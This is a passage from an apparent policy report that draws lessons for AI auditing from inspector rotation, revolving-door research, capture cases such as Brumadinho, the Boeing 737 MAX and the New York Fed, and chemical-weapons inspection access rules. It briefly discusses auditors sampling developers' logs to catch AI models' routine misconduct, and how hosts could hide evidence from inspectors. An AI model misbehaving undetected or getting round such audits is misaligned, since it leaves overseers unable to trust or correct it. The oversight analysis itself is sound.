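In practice, inspectors often left long before they reached the limit. If every inspector served the full five years, the average time in post at any moment would be about two and a half years. In November 1997, the average was 1.36 years for ordinary resident inspectors and 2.13 for senior ones. Many were therefore still learning the plant they inspected. In the 1997 financial year, 39 of roughly 175 resident staff left the programme, twice the rate of three years earlier. An AI audit organisation that loses staff quickly would have a similar problem, which a limit on long stays would not solve.

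Nobody seems to have measured what a longer stay does to a nuclear inspector's judgement. Callan wrote that the five-year limit had helped maintain objectivity, but offered no data. In 2025, the NRC's staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity over ten years. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affected recruitment and retention, but not of how it affected inspectors' findings. The NRC could compare the violations that inspectors report early and late in their stays, or before and after a handover, much as Lennox and colleagues did with audit adjustments.

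The other safeguards are sensible, but they also need staff and money. Current guidance from the NRC (2026) requires each resident inspector to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and normally has a new inspector overlap with the outgoing one for about three months. In its results for 2025, the NRC gave itself a red rating, the worst, on a measure of inspectors' objectivity through diverse experience. It blamed a government shutdown and expected to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices were also less than 90% staffed. An agency that extends inspectors' stays because it is short of people may also struggle to send them to another site for a week.

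The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that from 2024 one set of guidance imposed a firm seven-year maximum while another allowed exceptions, partly for efficiency. It warned that this inconsistency could contribute to an appearance of conflicts of interest. The NRC responded by dropping the firm maximum and keeping the exceptions, which now also apply to the ten-year limit.

Nobody has yet measured how long AI auditors take to learn a developer's systems, which would be the useful figure for deciding how long placements should last. If learning took three months, an auditor would spend half of a six-month placement on it, but only an eighth of a two-year one. Developers also rebuild their systems often, so some of an auditor's knowledge will go out of date even if the auditor stays. This weakens the case for very long placements, but it doesn't justify placements of only a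 few months.

### Analysts and lawyers who left for industry

Rotation does little about inspectors who hope to work for a company they inspect. Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about the "revolving door", the movement of people between an inspectorate and the industry it inspects.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings of the future employer with another agency's ratings of the same company. Before the move, the departing analysts' ratings became more generous than the other agency's and less informative about the company's credit. The study found no such inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies, so the result is hard to explain by a general difference in optimism.

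*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) studied analysts who rated securities built from bundles of loans. Those who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, except in Washington, where the researchers found some evidence of leniency.

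These findings are compatible because an inspector can attract an employer by being good at the job or by doing that employer a favour. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants a lawyer who knows how to win such cases, and it judged the lawyer by cases in which it was not the defendant. A company that hires its own credit analyst has gained directly from that analyst's leniency. Kempf's results show both effects. The departing analysts were less accurate on their future employer's securities, but those securities were a small part of what they rated.

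An invented example shows how an analyst's average error can hide favouritism towards one bank. Suppose an ordinary analyst's ratings are off by 10 points. A more talented analyst who wants a job at a particular bank is off by 14 points on that bank's securities and by 8 on all others. If the bank supplies 5% of the securities, the talented analyst's average error is 8.3 points, clearly better than the ordinary analyst's. The advantage disappears once the bank supplies a third of them (8 × 2/3 + 14 × 1/3 = 10). In both cases, investors who buy that bank's securities are worse off with the talented analyst, whose ratings of them are off by 14 points instead of 10.

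Neither Kempf nor deHaan and colleagues prove that the prospect of a good job makes inspectors work harder. Employers try to hire the most able people, who might have been just as accurate or aggressive without any hope of leaving. If so, a ban on job moves would not lower the quality of their work, though it might discourage them from becoming inspectors. The evidence of favouritism is stronger in this respect, because Cornaggia and colleagues compared the same analyst's treatment of different companies.

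### Auditors and developers in the same small job market

AI developers and auditors recruit from the same small group, perhaps a few hundred people who can examine a frontier model in depth. A rating agency analyst may grade dozens of companies and join only one, whereas an AI auditor may have three developers as clients and might be happy to work for any of them. In the invented example, favouring just one client of the three would cancel out the benefit of a more talented auditor. If the auditor favoured all three, there would be no unbiased audits to offset the harm.

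Evidence from another small market suggests that the second possibility is realistic. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Examiners who do not yet know which firm will offer them a job have reason to be lenient with every potential employer. The additional patents were of lower quality.

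Secrecy makes this worse for AI auditors. Any law firm can watch an SEC lawyer argue cases in open court and judge the lawyer's skill. Much of an AI auditor's best work stays in confidential reports that only the audited developer reads in full, so other employers see little of the auditor's skill, while the developer knows how hard the auditor pushed. If auditors published detailed reports under their own names, they could build a reputation with employers they have not audited. Some developers may also want to hire strict auditors, since they employ their own teams to look for flaws. An auditor who hopes to join such a team has more reason to be strict than one who hopes for a job in government relations.

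A cooling-off period is the standard remedy. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The delay alone reduces the temptation only slightly. If a job at a developer is worth an extra $1.5 million to an auditor, waiting a year lowers its present value by about 9%, to $1.36 million, at a discount rate of 10%. The larger deterrents are that the auditor needs an income in the meantime and that the developer may no longer want to keep an unwritten promise of a job a year later.

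In a small profession, a cooling-off period also takes scarce people out of work. Suppose 300 people can do deep audits or the equivalent work at developers, and 40 of them move between the two sides each year. A one-year ban on working for the other side would keep 40 people (13%) idle at any time, and a two-year ban would keep 80 (27%) idle. A narrower rule could bar auditors only from developers they had recently audited. Most auditors could then move without a break, provided that each had worked on only one or two developers. But if an audit organisation rotated its staff through every developer, this rule would bar them from all of them, so rotation and cooling-off periods can conflict.

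American law also requires a rating agency to act when an analyst leaves to join a company that they helped to rate. The agency must review the analyst's work on that company from the year before and correct any rating that the conflict influenced. An AI audit organisation could do the same by having a second person re-examine the evidence. Only one more person would learn the developer's secrets, and the review would focus on the kind of work in which Cornaggia and colleagues found the bias. For this to work, the organisation must keep the evidence after the auditor leaves, and auditors must report job talks when they begin, so that someone else can take over the audit before it is finished.

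Moves from developers to auditors need rules too. Former engineers know where a developer's records are and which explanations to doubt, and audit organisations would struggle to find enough skilled staff without them. But they should not assess a system they built or the work of a close former colleague, and they may still own shares in the company. Keeping them off audits of their former employer for a year or two would address most of these conflicts. They could audit other developers in the meantime, although they would know a competitor's methods. Staff can also take confidential information from an inspectorate to a firm it inspects, as happened when KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect.

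## Official investigations of captured inspectors

Audit records can show that inspectors favour some firms, but rarely how the favouritism began. Official investigators can sometimes find out, because they can demand emails, question staff under oath and compare what inspectors knew with what they signed. In four well-documented cases, inspectors came under different kinds of influence.

| Case | Who inspected | Main channel of influence |
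|---|---|---|
| Brumadinho dam, Brazil | A certifier hired by the mine's owner | Fear of losing the client |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the US regulator | Divided loyalty |
| US offshore oil and gas | Government officials | Gifts and hopes of a job |
| New York banks | Examiners working in the banks' offices | Deference |

These cases cannot show how common capture is. Inquiries follow disasters and scandals, and nobody investigates an inspector who resisted pressure and prevented a disaster. If 90% of inspectors depend on the inspected firm for future work, investigators who examine ten disasters will find such dependence in about nine of them, even if it caused none. Hindsight can also make an ambiguous email look like a clear warning. The cases are more useful for working out how capture happens and which rules failed to stop it.

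### The Brumadinho dam and the fear of losing a client

On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam, which holds back the wet waste from processing ore, collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil owned by the Brazilian company Vale. The collapse killed 272 people, counting two unborn children. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified the dam as stable in June and September 2018.

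Engineers describe a dam's stability with a safety factor, the strength of its material divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for the Brumadinho dam, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. An earlier analysis had also fallen below the internationally recognised minimum, according to an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, so both companies had reason to worry before the first certificate.

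Prosecutors trace the crime back to November 2017. They allege that Vale controlled its auditing firms through "retaliation and reward" (Agência Brasil, 2020). In their account, firms that disagreed with Vale's aims lost contracts, and TÜV SÜD gave in to pressure. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reports their claim that Vale replaced a firm reluctant to certify the dam with a willing one, and that it had replaced auditors for such refusals more than once. They blame a unit that Vale had created to improve safety after another deadly dam collapse in 2015. An AI developer's safety team could similarly choose lenient auditors if its managers judge it by whether the company passes its audits.

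Inquiries usually miss the cases where inspectors do their job by refusing to sign. The refusals in this case came to light only because the dam collapsed, and they protected no one because Vale could hire another firm. If the regulator had received every refusal and the reasons for it, the next certifier would have had to explain why it disagreed.

The safety factor also left room for argument. In slides for an inquiry by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, a Vale consultant quoted testimony from Potamos, a consultancy that had analysed the dam, about an alternative interpretation he had proposed. Such disagreements can be honest, but they also give a client a respectable reason to look for another opinion. Judgements about an AI developer's safeguards leave similar room for disagreement.

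TÜV SÜD's staff recognised the problem at the time. BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes an internal message from May 2018, the month before the first certificate: "The results and figures leave us in a very vulnerable position." A message in November said the dam had a liquefaction problem, meaning its wet material could lose strength and flow like a liquid. The BBC also found some evidence that inspectors worried about losing contracts. Prosecutors allege that Vale executives pressed Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, to sign "or risk losing the contract", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Namba testified that he had felt pressured.

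A further warning came two days before the collapse, when staff from Vale, TÜV SÜD and another inspection firm exchanged emails about inconsistent readings from the dam's automatic instruments and about five instruments that seemed not to be working. Namba said he learned of this only after the collapse.

Both companies dispute the prosecutors' account. Vale's executives apologised without accepting responsibility and said that the installations met the highest industry standards, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. TÜV SÜD says that its declaration described the dam's condition when the company sent it to Vale and came with a comprehensive report, and that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. Even if this is true, it is a weak defence of the certificate as a warning to the public, because people living below a dam will not read the technical report if the certificate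 says that the dam is stable.

An inquiry commissioned by Vale's board gave a less sinister explanation than the prosecutors did. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it found a "normalisation of deviance", in which people had grown used to warning signs and stopped treating them as urgent. Obtaining the certificate had become more important than the dam's safety. The inquiry concluded that some people at Vale knew the dam was fragile, but that its most senior managers did not. Vale had an interest in that last conclusion. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can pressure a certifier while its staff sincerely believe the certifier is too cautious.

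No court has yet decided who was criminally responsible. Prosecutors originally charged 16 people, 11 linked to Vale and five to TÜV SÜD, with homicide and environmental crimes, according to Rede Onda Digital. Hearings began in February 2026, and Itabira Online reports that the court plans to question the defendants between March and May 2027.

Several defendants have tried to end the case. In April 2026, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice revived the charges against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, two years after a lower court had dismissed them for lack of evidence (Agência Brasil, *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy*, 2026). In June, it unanimously rejected a Vale engineer's request to dismiss the case, according to the federal prosecutors' bulletin *Informativo 5/2026* (MPF, 2026). Three TÜV SÜD engineers had made a similar request (Costa, *Brumadinho*,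 2026). On 2 December, Schvartsman asked the Supreme Court to stop the proceedings against him (Pedroso de Campos, *Ex-Vale aciona STF para trancar ações por Brumadinho*, 2026).

In Germany, about 1,500 plaintiffs are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for more than €600 million. Their lawyer says that Brazilian staff had doubts and gave a presentation to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify the dam followed immediately. One Brazilian engineer testified that colleagues saw the German as a kind of superior (Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*). If this account is correct, some of the pressure came from inside the certifier, and a rule against threats from clients would not have been enough. The engineers would also have needed protection from their own managers.

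The court must still decide whether the German parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil, and its technical experts had not delivered their reports by late November (KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026)). ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the victims, reports in *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that Munich prosecutors have investigated a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 without bringing a charge, and that the time limit expires in January 2029.

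Such delays weaken the threat of punishment. At a discount rate of 10%, a fine due in eight years costs about half as much in today's money as one due immediately (1/1.1⁸ = 0.47). Vale has already faced one penalty over the certificate, a 2022 fine of 86 million reais (about $17 million) that a high court later upheld (Mining Magazine). The authorities imposed it partly because a stability declaration was issued despite the low safety factor. Vale argued that the law did not class the alleged conduct as corruption (Brasil de Fato).

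Certifiers became stricter almost at once. In March 2019, TÜV SÜD told Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams and that its earlier calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". Dozens of other Brazilian dams lost their certification that spring. Mining companies still paid the certifiers, so the most likely explanation is fear of prosecution or of another collapse. It is unclear whether that caution will last. In 2020, Brazil raised the maximum fines and banned dams of the type that had failed, whose upper levels rest on the waste itself, but mining companies generally still hire the firms that certify their dams.

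### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them. The FAA used to appoint such employees individually, and they reported directly to it. Under an arrangement that began at Boeing in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. They therefore represented the FAA while Boeing controlled their pay and careers.

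Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a program called MCAS acted on false data from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, reconstructs how the plane was approved.

The clearest warning came in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged that the result would be catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

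In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS to outsiders as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training, so they decided to present it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. More training could be expensive for Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator sessions. For an order of 200 planes, that would be $200 million.

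Boeing had evidence that its representatives felt this conflict. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Those who chose to reply may not have been typical, but even half these rates should alarm a regulator.

Divided loyalty does not explain all of these failures. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. These pilots were not acting as the FAA's representatives, so they might have deceived an entirely independent inspector as well. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. A judge dismissed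 the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 after a new settlement.

An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary also defended the system, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that more FAA involvement would not necessarily have produced a safer plane. Boeing's engineers knew much more about the aircraft than the FAA's staff did, but their knowledge could help the regulator only if they shared it. The simulator test is a serious example of their failure to do so.

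In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual representatives and prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with their work. An expert panel required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. It found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off. The reform appears to have helped, but Boeing kept its main source of power over these employees.

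The FAA also began issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX itself, a task it had previously delegated to Boeing. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates, with the two alternating weeks. As with the alternating bank examiners, comparing the faults found in each side's weeks could show whether Boeing's staff are more lenient.

An AI auditor could recreate the same problem on a small scale. Developers' systems are complicated, so an auditor may ask the developer's engineers to run tests or select logs. Those engineers would then work for the auditor while depending on the developer for promotion. The auditor could reduce the risk by choosing the logs itself and rerunning a few tests without the engineers' help.

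### Gifts and job hopes at the Minerals Management Service

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, had two conflicting jobs. It collected billions of dollars a year from oil and gas companies working on federal land and in federal waters, and it inspected offshore rigs for safety.

Earl Devaney, the department's inspector general, published his findings about the revenue side in September 2008. He described "a culture of ethical failure" in a programme near Denver that accepted oil and gas from producers instead of cash, then sold it. Between 2002 and 2006, about a third of the programme's staff took gifts such as meals, golf and ski trips from companies they dealt with. Two employees did so at least 135 times. Investigators also documented drug use and sexual relationships with people from the industry.

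The individual gifts were mostly modest. Staff told investigators that they had to socialise with the industry to learn about the market, and some believed that the usual ethics rules did not suit their commercial role. A government seller does need to know what buyers will pay, but that does not explain why staff let companies change their bids after winning, which investigators estimated cost the government about $4.4 million. Prosecutors declined to charge the two most senior officials Devaney had named.

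The 2008 reports were a warning about the rest of the agency. The Interior Department responded with ethics training and announced in 2009 that it would close the programme, but it left the same agency in charge of both revenue and safety.

In May 2010, Devaney's successor, Mary Kendall, described similar behaviour among rig inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. They had accepted hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sports events. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it, and reported no violations. The platforms may have been in good order, and nobody repeated the inspections to check, but an inspector seeking a job with the company should not have been inspecting them.

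The district manager explained that inspectors and oil workers had grown up in the same towns, and that most of the inspectors had worked on the same platforms. Kendall was most concerned about how easily people moved between the industry and the government. A ban on gifts would not affect friendships that began at school, and a district that recruits only former oil workers will keep hiring inspectors who have friends in the industry. Sending inspectors to platforms where they know nobody would be a better remedy.

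Kendall also reported that gift-taking had fallen sharply after the agency dismissed a regional supervisor in 2007 for accepting a trip from a drilling company. Visibly punishing a senior person seems to have deterred staff more than rules they had ignored for years. The evidence is limited, though, because inspectors may also have become more careful about hiding gifts.

A source told Kendall's office that inspectors let companies fill in inspection forms in pencil and then traced over the answers in ink. Investigators examined hundreds of files and found a few with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether anyone had falsified them.

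The report came out a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Most of the misconduct had happened years earlier, in a different district from the one that oversaw the well, though many people linked the two. The national commission on the spill instead emphasised that the agency lacked money and expertise, and that its revenue goals had taken priority over safety. Even an inspector who accepted no gifts could have lacked the knowledge to challenge BP's engineers.

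The government broke up MMS and, by October 2011, had separate agencies for collecting revenue, leasing areas for drilling and enforcing safety. It also barred inspectors from inspecting a former employer for two years. The split removed one conflict of interest, but congressional auditors reported in 2016 that the new safety agency had still not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. A government body that promotes its country's AI industry and also oversees audits of it has a similar conflict. Separating those functions would be sensible, but the auditors would still need enough skill and money.

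### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks, and for years its examiners had desks in those banks' offices. The supervised banks did not pay the examiners' salaries and could not dismiss them, and the examiners had a legal right to the banks' records. Of the four groups, they had the strongest formal protection against capture, which makes this case particularly relevant to embedded AI auditors.

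After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and delivered his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* in 2009. He described a culture in which staff feared contradicting their superiors and the search for consensus left findings with little force. Examiners also deferred to the banks, and one person told him that capture had set in within the first three weeks of the job.

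Three weeks is far shorter than any rotation period a regulator is likely to adopt. The three-week figure is one person's impression, but it suggests that some newcomers learn deference from their colleagues rather than through long friendship with the bank. Replacing one examiner at a time would do little to prevent this, and replacing the whole team would lose its knowledge of the bank.

Examiners also relied on the bank's goodwill for information. They could demand a document only if they knew it existed, but a friendly manager might mention something they would never have thought to request. Beim found that this made supervisors reluctant to antagonise the banks. Most AI auditors have even more reason to avoid antagonising developers, because they have no legal right to the documents.

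Beim recommended encouraging dissent and hiring people who would ask difficult questions. The New York Fed recruited more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014.

One set of recordings concerned a deal in which Goldman temporarily took over shares from Santander, a Spanish bank, helping it look better capitalised. The senior Fed official at Goldman privately called the deal "legal but shady". His team discussed asking Goldman about a clause that seemed to require the Fed's approval. At the meeting, an official raised the clause too politely to get more than a vague answer, which was a warning sign of capture. Afterwards, colleagues discussed how to follow up without discouraging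 Goldman from being open with them.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. The Fed denied that the finding was the reason and rejected the criticism of its supervision. Goldman said it did have a policy. A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the law she had relied on did not cover her complaint, so it never decided whose account was correct. Journalists also published only a small selection of the recordings, and Segarra had chosen what to record.

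Dudley told a Senate hearing in November 2014 that a bank supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. On this view, an examiner can reasonably try to keep a bank talking, so as to hear about problems early and have them fixed quietly. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish this from capture, because both produce polite meetings and few public penalties. One useful sign is whether the bank fixes the problem by an agreed date, and what the examiner does if it doesn't.

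By then, the Federal Reserve's board in Washington had taken more control over the supervision of the largest banks, so people without daily contact with a bank helped to judge it. After the recordings appeared, the board also ordered a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached senior officials. The results seem to have been mixed, since the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2016 that employees' willingness to share their views still varied between teams and between regional Reserve Banks.

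In 2023, the Fed's review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors worked for the San Francisco Fed, and the review also blamed a national shift towards lighter regulation, so their slowness does not prove that the New York reforms failed. It does show that an inspector can find a problem and still fail to act on it. (Goldman was also involved in a separate leak of confidential Fed documents, which concerned secrecy rather than deference.)

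Segarra's case would have been easier to judge if the New York Fed had routinely kept each examiner's original finding alongside the final one, with a signed reason for any change. An AI audit organisation could keep the same records with little effort. A back-checker could then see which findings had softened between the first draft and the published report, and whether each change followed new evidence or a conversation with the developer.

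## How inspectorates are allowed to see secrets

New York's bank examiners could demand any record they knew about. Many other inspectors must let the inspected party, or host, keep part of a site hidden. They include chemical weapons inspectors, nuclear inspectors and the experts who read software in American patent cases. At a British centre that examined equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, the inspectors could see almost everything, but Huawei paid them. Each arrangement lets inspectors reach some conclusions without taking the secrets away, but a dishonest host could exploit it.

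### Confidentiality rules for chemical weapons inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Before the treaty took effect, some American companies feared it would expose their trade secrets.

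In a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant played a spy. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that he worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money, just by looking around and reading plant records. The study called this a possible worst case, since he had two and a half days, no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues. It also judged that bribing an employee would usually be easier than infiltrating an inspection team. Bribery is probably also the easier way to get a frontier AI developer's secrets, since the developer has far more employees than auditors.

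Some companies have more to lose from inspections than others. At an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical explained that makers of common chemicals can buy their production methods on the open market, so an inspector may learn little of value. Dixie made small batches of speciality chemicals by methods it had developed itself, and an inspector watching one of its reactors could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients. A frontier developer's training methods are more like Dixie's secrets, because they lose much of their value once rivals know them.

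The treaty's confidentiality rules partly address these fears. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors to request only what they need and forbids them to record unrelated information they happen to learn. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the director-general judges that disclosure could cause damage. Staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant.

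A template from OPCW (2016) lists four possible markings for inspection reports: Highly Protected, Protected, Restricted and Unclassified. OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) says that sensitivity depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else. The second factor would be particularly useful in AI auditing. News that a developer ignored a safety warning could damage the developer but would not help a rival build a better model.

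OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years, and a separate ban on disclosing confidential information has no end date. The organisation limits inspectors' employment to seven years. In its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the OPCW says this limit makes it hard to retain the right mix of skills. Member states let it rehire former inspectors in November 2024, and it says this has noticeably improved its work. An AI audit organisation could also rehire former auditors after a break, which would restore expertise without showing old secrets to anyone new, though the returning auditors might resume old friendships with developers' staff.

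If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, and the annex gives companies no right to bring claims themselves.

A 1998 law, which the U.S. Code prints alongside *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999), lets American companies sue the US government if an inspector takes or discloses their secrets without authorisation. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy and other means. If the company then presents enough initial evidence, the government has to disprove the claim. This helps companies because theft is hard to prove. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a company's first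 sign of theft is often a foreign competitor selling a similar product more cheaply.

The law also directs the government to recover its money from those responsible and impose sanctions on them. A separate provision, *Confidentiality of information*, exempts companies' secrets from freedom-of-information requests. A small AI audit organisation could not compensate a developer for a stolen training method, so a government that made audits compulsory could offer a similar guarantee of compensation. The government would probably have to supervise auditors' security closely, since taxpayers would bear the cost of a leak.

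### Managed access to a suspected site

Under the treaty, any member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another. The host has the right to managed access, which means it can shield unrelated secrets as long as it helps the inspectors answer their question. The treaty text, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on a US government website, sets out the procedure.

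At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, the host learns which site they want to see. Site staff brief the team and point out anything they consider sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors write a plan and negotiate access to particular places. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant, for instance by partly uncovering equipment or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

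A host can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors may enter only a set number of buildings but choose which ones. Suppose a site has 50 buildings and they may enter ten. If the forbidden work takes place in one building, they have a 20% chance of entering it. If it takes place in five, they have a 69% chance of entering at least one. Random access can therefore reveal a widespread practice fairly reliably but easily misses a single hidden workshop. Likewise, an AI auditor who reads a random tenth of a developer's logs would probably notice routine misconduct by the developer's models, but would have only a 10% chance of seeing any one incident.

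The rules also leave a dishonest host time to hide evidence. The host need not let inspectors into the site until 108 hours after they reach the country, although it must start recording the vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of their arrival. Inspectors can check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private passenger cars. This makes some sense for chemicals, since a production line is too big for a person to carry out. However, an employee could carry a developer's incriminating logs out on a small drive or delete them. AI auditors would need someone to preserve those records before the developer knew which ones the auditors wanted.

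Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can report that the host country prevented them from reaching a conclusion. Their report must assess how much access they received and whether it was enough to do their job. The host sees a draft and can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW decides whether to do so. METR had less control over its report on frontier developers, because the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose.

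No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW, so nobody knows how well the full procedure would work against a determined cheat. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that American law lets the president block such an inspection and prohibits the OPCW from sending samples abroad for analysis. The treaty's supporters feared that other countries would copy these restrictions. If a host country blocks an inspection, the inspectors can conclude only that it refused.

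### What a chemical sample can reveal

Inspectors need samples because they cannot tell what is in a tank by looking at it. Under the treaty's *General Rules of Verification*, the host's staff normally take each sample while an inspector watches. The host can keep part of the sample, which is analysed on site where possible. If samples go elsewhere, at least two approved laboratories must analyse them, which allows their results to be checked against each other.

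The rules for interviews favour the host more. Its representatives sit in and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the host answers in writing. Inspectors may record any refusal in their report, and individual inspectors can attach differing observations. An AI developer's employees would probably be less candid about a safety problem with a manager in the room, so auditors should be able to interview them alone.

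Even a properly taken sample can expose more than the host intended. Kathleen Bailey, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who opposed the treaty, told the US Senate hearing about mock inspections by the US government, quoting a paper by Ray McGuire, a chemist at the laboratory. In one exercise, inspectors took soil and water from within a few metres of buildings where workers made rocket propellant. The laboratory could identify the type of propellant and key ingredients of some classified formulas, although it could not reproduce the exact recipes.

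McGuire added that many of the techniques would not be relevant to real inspections. This was less true of two exercises at commercial plants, which needed a narrower range of sophisticated tools. At one plant, analysts could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of how the plant made it. They used only soil and water from outside the buildings and a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer (GC-MS), the instrument OPCW inspectors use. It separates a sample into its compounds and identifies them by comparing them with a library of known ones.

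One solution is to let inspectors see only the compounds that matter to the treaty. McGuire and Martin, in *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis*, describe unfinished software that compared each sample with a library of about 70 compounds related to chemical weapons and hid everything else. The software recognised the nerve agent VX in one soil sample but missed three listed compounds that the experimenters had added to another. It found them only when the experimenters lowered the required match from 0.75 to 0.15, which they said could not be done in a real inspection. The analyst could not see the full results and so could not remove the background noise obscuring the compounds. An honest host could therefore pass an inspection it should have failed, and a dishonest one might add background noise on purpose.

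In practice, most hosts chose to show the inspectors more. OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-up Period* (2008) covers its first 13 industrial inspections with sampling, each in a different country. Eleven hosts let the inspectors use the instrument in "open" mode, and two insisted on "blinded" mode. In open mode, inspectors could also use a large commercial library to identify ambiguous compounds. The library was valuable because the OPCW's own database had no analytical data on three of the four listed chemicals that one plant had openly declared.

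None of the 13 inspections found undeclared chemicals of concern. The report credits careful preparation, including 11 one-day visits by member states to the OPCW's laboratory to see how the equipment worked. AI auditors could similarly let a developer's security staff examine their testing software beforehand, without revealing the test questions. This might persuade the developer to allow more open testing.

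### Nuclear inspectors and yes-or-no answers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and other civilian plants into weapons. Its standard agreement requires it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises instead of taking a copy.

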